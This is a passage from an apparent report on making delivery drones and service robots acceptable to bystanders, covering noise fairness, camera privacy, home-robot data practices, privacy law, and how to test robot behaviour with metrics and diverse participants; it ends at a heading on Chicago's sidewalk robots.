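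A city could also set a limit and minimize the total within it, as the planners for ground robots do. If no home may have an excess above 5 decibels, the single route is ruled out, and the planner can choose the lowest total among the rest. The limit protects the worst-off household, while minimizing the total keeps the planner from disturbing a whole district for a tiny gain.

### A simulated network over Austin

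Gao and colleagues tested these trade-offs only in simulation, on a map of Austin, Texas, with 292 census tracts (small areas used for population counts), 19 landing sites and 62 pairs of origins and destinations. The simulated aircraft were electric, carried up to six passengers and flew at 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 feet. American delivery drones have to stay below 400 feet, so these altitudes don't apply to them, but the same aims still conflict.

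The software set the number of aircraft per hour on each route to serve demand, limit noise above each tract's background level and save energy. When it optimized for demand alone, more than 35 of the 62 connections had all their demand met, ten got no flights, and noise spread across much of the city. When it shared flights equally instead, it met between 45% and 60% of demand on every connection, with somewhat less traffic and noise overall.

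Climbing from 1,000 to 3,000 feet lowers the sound exposure level (SEL) directly underneath from about 74 to 68 decibels, according to the study's noise model. It also uses 15% to 37% more energy, depending on the length of the trip. Most traffic moved to the top level when noise was the priority, but when energy was the priority, all of it stayed at the bottom level and the neighbourhoods got louder.

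The researchers then held the amount of service roughly constant and changed the fairness rule for noise. Minimising the total burden left a few central tracts with extremely high annoyance, while favouring the worst-off tracts made the burden much more even. But when they compared two versions of eight complete plans, one minimising the total burden and the other promoting equality, the equal versions served considerably less demand on average. A city that wants to spare its worst-affected neighbourhoods should therefore expect fewer flights as well as different routes.

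A city would need to change some of the study's choices before using the method. The formula counts each tract equally, however many people live there, so its "total" is a sum over areas rather than people. A single figure for a tract can also hide one badly affected street. And the software allowed noise up to 25 decibels above the background, which exceeds the level at which the 1971 findings suggest people would threaten legal action.

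The most contentious choice is steering flights towards places that are already noisy, which the researchers call ambient noise masking. This makes sense over a motorway or a factory, where people are less likely to notice an aircraft. But if a neighbourhood has background noise of 65 decibels and the aircraft also produce 65, the formula records no harm, even though the combined level rises to 68. Under the FAA's test, a lasting rise of that size at that level would be significant.

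The American test permits a large increase in noise in a quiet suburb, while the Austin formula permits more noise beside a busy road, where some residents may live because they can't afford to live elsewhere. A planner could avoid both problems by limiting how far drone noise exceeds the background at every home, as well as the combined level of drone and background noise there.

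## Privacy, refusal and control for the people nearby

Residents can hear a drone and count its flights, but they can't tell what its camera recorded or who will see the footage. A robot that moves quietly and keeps its distance can still film everyone nearby. Removing the camera would often make the machine more dangerous, because the camera helps the software tell a child from a bollard or check that nobody is standing where a parcel will land. Designers therefore have to work out how little the machine can record, keep and share while still moving safely.

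### Sensors and resolution

A colour camera records faces, screens and letters along with obstacles, while a depth camera records only how far away things are. Semantic segmentation turns a picture into areas labelled "person", "chair" or "floor". In *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences*, Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) showed 62 people examples of all three. 77% of the participants said colour images could violate privacy, and participants more often described the depth and segmented images as protecting it.

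Both alternatives have drawbacks. Segmentation usually starts from a colour image, so it protects people's privacy only if the robot discards the original. A robot with only a depth sensor can't read a "pavement closed" sign or see the colour of a traffic light.

Designers can also keep the colour camera and lower its resolution. Most participants found images of a face or an identity card acceptable at 32×32 pixels or fewer, and preferred 16×16 or fewer. They also preferred a camera that captures a coarse image to software that degrades a sharp one afterwards, which makes sense because such a camera never produces a sharp image that could leak.

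In a second study, 149 people looked at stills from a robot's camera as it drove past a face, a passport, a credit card or a private chat. They chose the highest resolution at which each picture seemed to contain no private information. The most common answer was 32×32 pixels when the robot was more than 3 metres away and 16×16 at about 1 metre. Below half a metre, answers shifted further towards 16×16 and 8×8.

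A low-resolution camera captures more detail of a face as it gets closer. At 3 metres, a camera with a 90-degree view and 32 pixels per row captures a strip 6 metres wide. Each pixel covers about 19 centimetres, so a face takes up less than one. At 45 centimetres, the same face is about five pixels wide. Huang and colleagues propose that the robot lower its camera's resolution as it approaches something private, and that users choose the resolution levels.

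At this resolution, the software could easily miss a white cane, because a cane 2 centimetres thick covers only about a tenth of one pixel's width at 3 metres. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that low resolution can worsen navigation, but they didn't ask participants in the studies to weigh privacy against collisions. The participants were also young (27 on average) and were looking at pictures online. A depth sensor could detect the cane while the colour camera stays at low resolution, but this would require extra hardware.

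### Processing, storage and viewing

Pictures are easier to protect if they never leave the machine. *Advanced Algorithms for Autonomous Guidance of Solar-powered UAVs* (2024) notes that private information can leak through intercepted transmissions as well as through filming. Processing on board avoids the risk of interception, but it uses battery power and limits the size of the software. A large vision-language model that judges whether people are queuing may have to run on a remote server, in which case the robot has to send it pictures of the queue.

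Blurring is the usual compromise when pictures leave the device. *No Peeking through My Windows* (2019) describes onboard drone software that detects windows by their edges in order to obscure them. The software fails on unusually shaped windows, and the drone's small computer limits how complex the detection can be.

Blurring systems hide only what they detect. If software detects a face in 95% of frames and a pedestrian appears in 30, one or two frames on average will show the face clearly, and one is enough to identify someone. Blurring a whole region around each detected person for several frames would cover more of the missed faces, but it would also hide more of the street from a remote operator, including a hand raised to stop the robot.

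Storing video involves a similar trade-off. A robot could overwrite its video every 30 seconds and save a clip only after a collision or an emergency stop. It would then keep no footage of nearly everyone it passes, but there would be nothing to check if a pedestrian complained the next day about a close pass. The robot could instead keep a log of its speed and its distance from people, which would show whether it broke a 0.6-metre limit without showing who was there. Deleting video also leaves designers without training material like the SCAND recordings, though they could separately record people who agree to take part.

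Companies should limit which employees can view a robot's pictures, because secure storage alone doesn't prevent too many of them from watching. A company can restrict access to the operator handling a particular problem and log each viewing so that an auditor can check it. If each viewing needed approval, handing control to an operator would take longer, so the approval requirement should have an exception for emergencies, such as a robot stuck on a crossing.

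In *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025), participants judged scenarios in which a coaching robot disclosed users' personal data. Letting users approve or reject a disclosure did the most to make the robot's behavior seem appropriate, while information about data collection had little effect without that control. Pedestrians may react differently to robots they pass, but a recording light on a sidewalk robot also informs people without giving them any control other than walking away.

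### Routes and camera angles

A drone can also protect people's privacy by flying where there is less to film. Treating all private places as no-fly zones is simplest, but may leave no route when they cover much of the map. *Advanced Algorithms for Autonomous Guidance of Solar-powered UAVs* therefore combines hard and soft constraints. The planner makes only the areas with the highest privacy risk no-fly zones, assigns the others a numerical risk, and looks for the path with the lowest total risk.

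In an invented example, a drone has three routes to a customer. The direct one takes 100 seconds but crosses a school playground, which the planner has closed. The second takes 110 seconds and passes over 12 gardens, and the third follows a main road for 130 seconds and passes over two. If each garden adds a penalty of 3 seconds, the costs are

Second route: 110 + 12 × 3 = 146

Third route: 130 + 2 × 3 = 136

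The drone follows the road, so the customer waits 30 seconds longer than if it had taken the direct route. If the planner had closed every garden to drones, it would have found no route.

The 2024 study compares its planner with others in computer simulation. Simulations can show which route scores best on the chosen measure of risk, but not whether residents feel less watched. Homes beside the road in the example would also get more of the noise.

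A drone can film gardens even if its route avoids flying over them. At the 225 feet (69 metres) that Amazon adopted over Richardson, a downward camera with a 60-degree view would cover a circle about 79 metres across, wide enough to include gardens on both sides of a road. Narrowing the view to 30 degrees would shrink the circle to about 37 metres, but the drone would have less warning of obstacles. Flying higher makes the drone quieter on the ground and each person smaller in the picture, but brings more gardens into view.

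The drone could use the narrow view while cruising and the wide one only while descending. This would help the neighbours of frequent customers least, because the drone most needs a clear picture of the ground when it is lowering a parcel next door.

### What people would let a home robot record

The trade-offs are sharper indoors, where a robot may work for hours among people's belongings. In the 2026 American survey, Mathur and colleagues asked 200 adults what they would let a robot in their home use and store. Respondents could tick several options for each type of robot, and the researchers told them that a remote operator would be able to see the data. These are the shares who ticked each one:

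| Robot and storage | Speech during interaction | Continuous speech | Video during interaction | Continuous video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, local | 76.5% | 23.0% | 63.0% | 19.0% |
| Autonomous, cloud | 68.5% | 9.0% | 46.0% | 6.0% |
| Remotely operated, local | 66.0% | 13.5% | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Remotely operated, cloud | 61.0% | 6.5% | 42.0% | 4.5% |

The timing of the recording mattered most. For an autonomous robot with local storage, limiting video to direct interaction raised acceptance by 44 percentage points. Moving that video to the cloud lowered acceptance by 17 points, and adding a remote operator lowered it by 11. A maker that can add only one protection should probably switch the camera off between tasks, though a robot that must detect an elderly person's falls can't do this.

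The percentages may understate acceptance because they count people who left a question blank as accepting none of the options. Blanks rose from 31 for the autonomous robot with local storage to 72 for the remotely operated one with cloud storage, which suggests that many blanks were refusals. If none were, the share accepting video during interaction in the last row would be 66% instead of 42%.

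Only 16.5% of respondents mentioned data privacy when they described their concerns in their own words. People may not think about how a camera stores its data until somebody asks, so an open question alone would have made privacy look like a minor issue. Respondents answered about their own homes, so the survey can't show what they would accept as guests in someone else's.

### What makers of home robots offer

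The American company 1X began taking orders in October 2025 for NEO, a humanoid robot that costs $20,000, or $499 a month. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), in *NEO Home Robot*, announced that owners could schedule a company "Expert" to guide the robot through chores it doesn't know. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the expert is an employee in the United States who looks through the robot's cameras and steers it with a virtual-reality headset. The owner has to book the session and then admit the expert by voice or phone. While the expert is connected, the lights on the robot's ears change colour.

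This is real consent, but only the owner gives it. A guest or a cleaner has to know what the colour means, and 1X's product page, *NEO*, describes lights that show things such as battery level and attention. On the same page, 1X invites owners to pilot the robot themselves from anywhere in the world. The review *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) warns that domestic abusers could misuse robots in the home, and requiring the owner's approval doesn't protect anyone when the owner is the abuser. A robot could reduce the danger by announcing every remote session aloud and letting anyone in the room end it.

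Owners can also make rooms off-limits to the robot. Ynetnews' *NEO* says the robot may not enter these rooms under remote control, whereas SMARTmania reports that it never enters them at all, so an off-limits bathroom never gets cleaned. A total ban would give more privacy but make the robot less useful, so a buyer would need to find out which rule applies.

The accounts of blurring differ too. SMARTmania reports that 1X promises to blur people in the picture, while Ynetnews reports a promise to blur anyone who doesn't wish to appear. To blur only those who object, the robot would have to recognise them, which probably means storing descriptions of their faces. Blurring everyone avoids this. SMARTmania points out that letters on the table would still be visible even if faces were blurred.

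Sound has had less attention. Jang and colleagues say that NEO recognises when someone is addressing it and can recall earlier conversations. If it does this by sound, its microphones must be on before anyone speaks to it, which is close to the continuous listening that few people in the survey accepted. The robot could process the audio on board and discard everything not addressed to it.

1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, presents privacy as a sliding scale in which the robot works better the more data its owner gives up, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. Owners can opt out of having their data used to improve NEO, according to the company FAQ quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025). A lawyer told TechRadar that it is virtually impossible to remove someone's data completely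 from a model already trained on it, so the choice to opt out matters most at the start.

Another American company, Figure, has published results that weaken the case for collecting data in every customer's home. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports the company's claim that its robot tidied rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 unfamiliar homes without collecting data in them. The company says that in a controlled comparison, the robot completed whole tasks 56% of the time with pretraining on recordings of human behaviour and 9% without it. Nobody outside the company has reviewed the results, the robot isn't on sale, and a 44% failure rate would still leave a lot of work for remote operators.

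Weave Robotics, which began selling a stationary laundry-folding robot in February 2026, relies more on physical measures. Its mobile successor, Isaac 1, has hardware controls for disabling the cameras, according to Halk TV's *Bu robot çamaşırlarınızı katlıyor, çarşafınızı değiştiriyor*. In privacy mode, the robot lowers its body to less than a metre so that its cameras capture only the floor. Visitors can check this at a glance, which they can't do with blurring software, but the robot can't do chores while lowered.

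Weave's terms for remote operation seem less strict than 1X's. Fox News reports that Isaac 1 works autonomously by default but that remote staff may step in when a task requires it. It is unclear from that wording whether the owner approves each session.

People nearby also can't easily find out how long companies keep footage of them. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated the day before NEO's launch, covers the company's website and customer data. It doesn't mention the robot's cameras or other people in the home, and it gives no fixed period for keeping data. A separate policy for the robot could fill these gaps, but until a maker publishes one, owners can't tell guests when the company will delete images of them.

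### Ways for a bystander to refuse

Making rooms off-limits to a home robot works because one household controls the robot's map. Outdoors, the nearest equivalent is an opt-out that keeps drones out of the airspace around an address. EU rules let governments create restricted drone zones for privacy reasons, but a householder can only request one. In the United States, whether residents can opt out of overflight depends largely on whether the operator lets them.

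Opt-outs can also combine to block routes. Suppose a suburb has ten homes per hectare and each opt-out closes the airspace within 50 metres of the home. If one home in ten opts out, at random, about 54% of the suburb is closed. If one in five does, about 79% is closed, and a drone would probably find no continuous route through. Well before that point, flights would concentrate over the households that hadn't opted out, including those that had never heard of the scheme. A city could reduce the radius, or it could weigh ordinary requests against other factors when planning routes and close airspace only for people with a particular need, such as residents of a women's refuge.

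Refusing drone deliveries is simpler, because a landlord or householder can tell the operator not to land on the property. This doesn't help someone whose neighbour accepts deliveries, because the drone's camera may film their garden during each descent.

A stop command suits ground robots better than drones. A sidewalk robot can have a large stop button for anyone nearby, placed within reach of wheelchair users, and a spoken command for people who can't see the button. To limit abuse, each press could make the robot pull aside for only ten seconds, and repeated presses could call an operator. A drone that stopped overhead would prolong the noise and filming, so a "leave" command would be more useful.

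In a home, it makes sense to let anyone turn the camera off but only the owner turn it back on. When someone turns it off, the robot should tell the owner, in case the camera was being used to detect falls. This doesn't help people who can't use the command or don't understand what they are refusing. Experts in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* doubted whether some nursing-home patients could give informed consent to data collection.

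A contact label lets people object afterwards. Many American states require a sidewalk robot to carry its operator's name, contact details and an identification number. A pedestrian can photograph these, but a blind person can't read them and nobody can read a label on a drone at 225 feet. The label also does little to help if the person who answers can't find the record of the trip or delete the footage.

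American remote identification rules require most registered drones to broadcast an identification code, their position, height and speed, and the location of the control station or take-off point. A resident can pick up the signal with a suitable phone and app. However, the FAA shares the registered owner's name with police and other authorities but not with the public, and the signal doesn't show whether the camera recorded anything.

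*Privadome* (2022) tries to tell residents whether a delivery drone had them in view. The system works out the drone's direction from two successive positions and checks whether the person was inside the camera's cone of vision. Suppose a drone is flying north with a forward camera that covers 90 degrees, 45 on each side of its course. Someone 40 metres ahead and 30 metres to the east is 37 degrees off that course and inside the cone. If they were still 40 metres ahead but 60 metres to the east, they would be 56 degrees off and outside it.

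The person and the regulator make this calculation jointly using secure two-party computation, a cryptographic method that combines two parties' data without revealing either party's data to the other. The person gets a shortlist of drones without reporting their own movements to the government. Of all these tools, this one is built most directly for bystanders. But a wall may have blocked a listed drone's view of the person, and the person still needs some right to make the operator answer.

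### Data protection law

European law provides such a right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to pictures that could identify a person, whether or not that person is a customer. An operator needs a legal basis before it starts filming. Because asking every pedestrian for consent is impractical, it would normally rely on its "legitimate interests". The filming must then be necessary, and people's rights must not outweigh those interests. An operator would struggle to show that it needed sharp images if its robot could navigate just as safely with coarser ones.

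The operator must also tell people who is filming and why, collect no more data than it needs, and build data protection into the design and default settings. Before monitoring public places systematically and on a large scale, it must assess the risks in writing. The law sets no single deadline for deleting video, but in their guidance, Europe's data protection authorities expect operators to delete it within a few days in most cases and to give a stronger justification for keeping it beyond 72 hours.

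Bystanders can ask for a copy of their data, object to its use and in many cases have it erased. These rights are hard to exercise when a robot or drone has blurred every face, because the operator may be unable to find the person in the footage. The law doesn't require operators to keep identifying data just to answer such requests. That seems right, because operators would otherwise have to identify everyone they record.

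EU data protection law exempts people who film for purely personal or household purposes. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this exemption did not cover a man whose home security camera also filmed the public footpath. An owner whose robot stays indoors can probably rely on the exemption, but the robot's maker can't if it uses the footage to train its software. A guest filmed by the robot would therefore have a claim against the maker even without one against the host.

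The United States had no general federal data privacy law in 2025, when TechRadar counted 20 states with their own. Most of these state laws let companies collect ordinary personal data by default, but give residents the right to see it, delete it and stop its sale. Many exempt smaller companies, and residents usually can't sue under them.

Some narrower laws are stricter. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry, and lets people sue those that don't. Sony couldn't sell its robot dog Aibo there because it recognizes faces, according to TechRadar. Texas prohibits using a drone to photograph people or private property with intent to conduct surveillance, but a delivery company can argue that its camera is for navigation. A Richardson resident who wants to know how long a drone operator keeps its pictures may therefore have to rely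 on what the operator discloses.

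## Testing whether the behaviour is acceptable

Limits on distance, noise and filming are guesses about what people will accept until someone tests the finished machine. It makes sense to start in simulation, then stage encounters with volunteers, and finish with a supervised public trial. Each step costs more and exposes more people to the machine's mistakes, so designers should try to find its faults as early as possible.

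### From simulation to the street

Designers can put a robot through thousands of simulated encounters without endangering anyone. These tests can rule out planners that hit people, get stuck or fail to arrive. Scores from different simulators are hard to compare because each measures different things. According to the survey by Cai and colleagues, the simulator SEAN 2.0 records collisions, completed tasks and time spent standing still, while the benchmark SocNavBench also records how much the robot disrupts pedestrians.

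Simulated pedestrians, such as those in the tests by Chen and colleagues, are also more cooperative than real ones. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) reports tests with 80 people in Michigan and Toulouse, who worked in pairs to build towers of blocks while a robot drove among their tables. When the robot made room for people, they often didn't make room for it, so planners that relied on cooperation performed worse. Success in simulation is therefore a reason to move on to the next test, but it isn't evidence that people will accept the robot.

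In a staged encounter, volunteers meet the real robot in a situation the testers have arranged. These encounters can rule out behaviour that many people find frightening or confusing. The volunteers should come from outside the company. Francis and colleagues report that robotics researchers forgave more errors than people new to robots did, and that the staff who looked after the robots forgave the most. Some robots with a good safety record around their developers later collided with visitors, probably because the developers had unknowingly learned to keep out of the way.

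In a supervised public trial, the robot works on a real route while someone stays close enough to stop it. This can reveal common problems that nobody thought to stage, such as a school run that fills the pavement at half past three. It can't rule out rare accidents, and a few weeks is too short to show how residents will feel once the novelty has worn off. Testers should count every intervention by the supervisor as a failure, because without the supervisor the robot would have had to handle the situation alone.

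Drones can go through the same steps. An operator can calculate the noise at each home, fly over volunteers who are reading or talking indoors, then run a few deliveries while researchers survey the households under the route.

### From a principle to a pass mark

Francis and colleagues define a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its goals without making the experience of those around it worse. They divide this aim into eight principles, shown here with an example of how a robot could fail each one:

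| Principle | What it asks of the robot | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Don't harm people, other robots or property | It runs over someone's foot |
| Comfort | Don't cause annoyance or stress | It follows close behind a walker |
| Legibility | Let people see what it is about to do | It turns aside at the last moment |
| Politeness | Be considerate in movement and signals | It cuts in front of someone |
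| Social competency | Follow local customs and laws | It keeps left where people keep right |
| Understanding other agents | Predict what others will do and allow for it | It drives between two people who are talking |
| Proactivity | Take the initiative to prevent or end a conflict | It and a pedestrian both wait at a door |
| Fitness to context | Weigh the other principles to suit the place and task | It drives as fast in a nursery as in an office |

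A principle such as comfort is too vague to test until someone applies it to a particular situation. Francis and colleagues propose writing a "scenario card" for each situation. Their card for a head-on meeting describes a robot and a person approaching each other in a space wide enough for both to pass. The robot fails if it hits the person or doesn't get through within a time limit. The card lists comfort and politeness as qualities to measure, but gives no minimum for either.

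A city could, for example, run the test in a corridor 3 metres wide and require the robot to touch nobody, stay at least 0.6 metres from everyone and get through within 30 seconds. Sensors can check these three conditions. Only the participants can say how comfortable they felt, so the city would also require at least 90% of the people in each group to rate their comfort 4 or 5 out of 5.

The 90% figure is a judgement about how many uncomfortable people a city should tolerate, so the operator shouldn't choose it. The city also needs to set the figure before the test. Otherwise, if the robot scores 82%, it will be tempting to call that good enough.

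### What the usual metrics measure

Success rate is the share of trips in which the robot reaches its goal. Path efficiency compares the distance it drove with the shortest possible route. The most common version, success weighted by path length (SPL), combines the two:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ × lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of trips, *S* is 1 for a successful trip and 0 for a failed one, *l* is the shortest possible length and *p* is the length the robot drove. A robot that reaches 8 of 10 goals, driving 12 metres each time when 10 would have been enough, scores 0.8 × 10/12, or 0.67. The extra 2 metres lower the score even if the robot drove them to avoid interrupting a conversation.

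Time to collision is how long it would take the robot and a person to collide if both kept moving as they are. When they are 4.8 metres apart and approaching head-on at a combined 2.4 metres per second, it is 2 seconds. If their paths would narrowly miss, there is no collision to time, although the person may still be alarmed. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, use a projected time to collision, which depends on how fast the gap between the two is shrinking:

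t = |d|² / (d · v)

Here *d* is the line from the robot to the person, and *v* is the velocity at which they approach each other. If the person is 3 metres ahead and 1 metre to the side, and they are closing at 2.4 metres per second along the corridor, the result is (3² + 1²) / (3 × 2.4), or about 1.4 seconds. The robot would pass a metre away, but the measure still registers a fast approach.

Testers often report personal space violations as the share of a trip that the robot spends within a set distance of someone, such as 0.5 metres. If a robot spends three seconds of a 60-second trip that close to a pedestrian, the figure is 5%. If it then drives down an empty street for another minute, the figure falls to 2.5%, though the pedestrian's experience was the same. Counting the people whose space the robot entered avoids this problem.

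### Asking the people who met the machine

Researchers often use standard questionnaires so they can compare results. Godspeed, one of the best known, measures how humanlike, lively, likeable and intelligent a robot seems, and how safe people feel around it. The Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS) measures warmth, competence and discomfort. Stratton and colleagues combined the RoSAS discomfort questions with NASA's Task Load Index, which measures how demanding people find a task, because a robot can also make people's work harder.

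Many questions in the Godspeed questionnaire have little to do with a delivery robot, which doesn't need to seem alive. *Social Navigation for Tour-guide Robot* (2026) kept only the parts on intelligence and safety, and used two items on humanlike and elegant movement to measure how easy the robot was to follow. A shorter form tires people less, but a robot can move elegantly and still be hard to follow. Jafari and colleagues asked pedestrians directly about comfort, smoothness, distance and speed. Their answers can also help engineers find faults, since if people are happy with the distance but not the smoothness, for example, the steering probably needs work.

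Francis and colleagues advise keeping questionnaires short, offering answers that fit the question (such as a scale from "unsafe" to "safe") and letting people answer "not applicable". Testers should also ask, as in an attitude survey, whether people would accept the machine passing them every day.

Having people report unease as they feel it shows when it began more precisely than a questionnaire filled in afterwards. In *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs* (2026), ten employees of a forklift maker met automated vehicles in virtual reality and squeezed a trigger harder the more threatened they felt. Their responses show engineers which part of the vehicle's approach to change, though people who have to keep reporting their fear may pay more attention to it.

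### Whether metrics agree with people

Testing would take much less work if metrics could replace questionnaires. In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) recorded 24 runs of a real robot among people and calculated 11 common metrics for each. They then showed overhead animations of the runs to 70 people in Italy, Spain and France, who rated how unobtrusive, friendly, smooth and farsighted the robot was.

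A computer sorted the runs into two groups, once by the ratings and once by the metrics. On a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no better than chance, the agreement was −0.04. It rose to 0.54 with the best combination of metrics, a set of five that included average speed and closeness to people. However, the researchers chose this set by trying all 2,047 possible combinations on the same 24 runs, so some of the improvement is probably luck. The set would need to work on new runs before anyone relied on it.

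Distance measures agreed fairly well with most of the ratings, but hardly any metric captured smoothness, which may matter a great deal to pedestrians. In *Stability and Comfort*, Jafari and colleagues found that people were less comfortable with two self-driving planners than with a robot that a person steered remotely, and the ratings suggested that the planners' jerkier movement was the reason.

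A metric learned from people's ratings can do better. Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, collected 4,402 ratings of robot trips, most of them simulated, and trained a neural network to predict them. They then compared its predictions and the usual metrics with people's ratings of trips it had not seen. A correlation of 1 or −1 would be a perfect match and 0 would be none:

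| Metric | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Learned metric | 0.80 |
| Collisions with people | −0.39 |
| Success | 0.37 |
| Share of trip within 0.4 m of a person | −0.32 |
| Shortest time to collision | 0.12 |
| Path efficiency | 0.11 |
| Smallest distance to a person | 0.01 |

The correlation for smallest distance is misleading because it measures only how well a straight line fits the data. Comparing rankings instead raised it to 0.40. People probably care about extra room when the robot is close and hardly at all when it is far away, as they did with Bretin's drone.

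The learned metric's scores also depend on the robot's task. Close passes scored better when the robot was looking for a fire extinguisher during a fire than when it was carrying a deadly virus. But the data cover only small indoor areas, and the raters watched from above, so the metric isn't ready for evaluating robots on a pavement.

The researchers' choice of raters is more worrying. They kept 22 of the 49 raters, excluding people who skipped control questions, contradicted themselves or differed too much from the average opinion. This removes careless answers, but it could also remove someone who walks with a stick and rates every close pass as terrible.

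Ratings from people who met the robot in person are harder to predict. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026), 32 volunteers walked towards a robot in a corridor 3.2 metres wide, giving 158 usable passes. Projected time to collision was most strongly linked to comfort, at 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by the smallest distance between person and robot at 0.22 and speed at 0.21.

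Jafari and colleagues combined six measures into a predictor of comfort that was right in 96 of 145 passes (66%). Always guessing "comfortable" would have been right in 95. The predictor is still somewhat informative, since people were comfortable in 78% of the passes it classed as comfortable and 49% of the others. These results may be too favourable, because the researchers tested the predictor on the data they had used to build it.

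Measures of efficiency can miss an improvement in people's experience of a robot, or even rise when that experience gets worse. In *Look Further* (2026), a delivery robot that detected people from farther away made a better impression when it met them head-on, but they didn't get past it any faster. Stratton and colleagues found that when their robot moved more efficiently, people often became slower and less comfortable. They also found that the usual measure of how accurately software predicts people's movements did not reliably indicate what people thought of the robot. A supplier who advertises better predictions has therefore not shown that pedestrians will notice any benefit.

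Changing a robot's behaviour and asking people again gives stronger evidence than a correlation. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues, 2026) used 2,964 ratings from 60 people who had followed a robot in virtual reality. Its model predicted which behaviour would look incompetent and proposed alternatives. Online raters scored behaviour that had looked incompetent 83% higher for competence after the change. But a robot can look competent while driving through a queue, so this doesn't show that bystanders would accept the robot's behaviour.

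Some researchers use a vision-language model to judge the behaviour. Fang and colleagues asked 54 people to choose the best of three or four paths drawn on pictures, and found that the model's top two choices included the most popular path in most scenes. This test is easy to pass, because two paths picked at random would include the most popular one between half and two-thirds of the time.

For now, metrics are useful for rejecting a bad planner before testing it with people, and for checking that an update hasn't made a good one worse. A decision to put robots on a street should be based on feedback from people who have encountered them.

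### How many people and encounters are enough

Suppose 100 people each try an old planner and a new one, and 60 prefer the new one. The usual formula for the uncertainty in a percentage is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With *p* at 0.6 and *n* at 100, the margin is about 10 percentage points. A slightly more accurate formula gives a 95% interval from 50% to 69%. The result is weak evidence, because the public could be anywhere from almost evenly split to more than two to one in favour. If 240 of 400 people preferred the new planner, the interval would be about 55% to 65%, which is much better evidence that most people prefer it, but doesn't show that they want it on their street.

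The formula assumes that the answers are independent. The 158 passes in *Empirical Prediction* came from 32 people, and someone who is nervous on one pass will probably be nervous on the next, so these passes provide less information than 158 passes with different people would.

Incidents are harder to rule out because they are rare. Suppose a robot completes 300 encounters without one. If the true incident rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a 1% rate is still barely plausible. In general, after *n* encounters without an incident, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*.

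If 1 in 100 encounters led to an incident, a robot that meets 400 people a day would cause four incidents a day. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the operator would need about 30,000 encounters without an incident, on streets like those where the robot will work. A short public trial can't provide that many, so testers also have to stage dangerous situations, using dummies where a mistake could hurt someone.

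### People an average leaves out

Suppose 95 people who walk without difficulty give a robot an average comfort rating of 4.5 out of 5, and five wheelchair users give it an average of 1.5. The overall average is 4.35, which looks excellent even though the robot was uncomfortable for almost all the wheelchair users.

Many studies don't include such a group. The participants in *Empirical Prediction* were 23 to 41 years old, and most already knew mobile robots. *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026) recruited ten people through a notice in a mechanical engineering department. The learned metric has a related weakness. Its data record where people are and which way they face, but not whether they use a wheelchair or a white cane, so it can't directly learn that the same pass can be fine for one person and frightening for another.

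Testers should decide in advance which groups they need, recruit a set number from each and apply the pass mark to each group separately. Each group needs more than a few people. If ten blind people meet the robot and none has a problem, the true failure rate for blind people could still be as high as about 26%. With 30 people, it could be as high as about 10%. But a single wheelchair user who can't get past a parked robot is enough to prove that it blocks the way.

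Each group also needs its own situations:

- Blind people should meet the robot with a cane and with a guide dog. The testers need to know whether its sensors detect both, and whether people can tell from the sound where it is and what it is doing.
- Wheelchair users should meet it at the narrowest part of the route and at a dropped kerb, both when it is moving and when it has broken down.
- Children may run at the robot, hide behind it or try to climb on it. Testers can begin with child-sized dummies and then invite children to meet a slow robot, with their parents' consent and an adult ready to stop it.

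Organisations of disabled people can help find participants and choose which situations to test. Testers should pay people for their time, cover their transport and offer to read the questions aloud. Otherwise, the test will mainly include those who find it easiest to take part, who may also have the least trouble with the robot.

### What the standards ask for

ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization, deals mainly with physical safety, so a robot could meet the standard and still annoy the people it passes. It requires makers of robots that work close to people to identify hazards, reduce risks and check that protections such as emergency stops work. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including home helpers and machines that carry people. ISO's revision widens the scope to service robots, so a buyer should check which edition a certificate refers to.

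The ISO 4448 series is about robots in public areas such as pavements, and is meant to cover how they behave around pedestrians. Part 1, published in 2024, is an ISO technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements. A permit that only demands "compliance with ISO 4448" may therefore give an inspector nothing to check. The city needs to name a part that contains requirements or write its own limits.

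IEEE 7000, which the engineering association IEEE published in 2021, addresses ethical concerns during design. Its steps resemble those of value-sensitive design but add a written record. Of the three, it comes closest to covering acceptability. However, it prescribes only a process, so two companies could both follow it and choose very different passing distances.

A robot can be certified to any of these standards without being accepted by the people on a particular street. A city can address this by putting two sets of requirements in its permit. The safety requirements would include braking distance, contact force and the emergency stop, which engineers can test. The acceptability requirements would cover comfort in each group, the width left for a wheelchair and how often pedestrians have to step aside. The robot should have to meet both sets, so that an operator can't use a good safety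 record to excuse a robot that forces people off the pavement.

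## After launch: permits, complaints and changed limits

Even after careful testing, some mistakes in a machine's limits will show up only once the service is running. Whether anyone corrects them depends on the terms of the permit, who counts the complaints and who can require a change.

### Chicago's sidewalk robots

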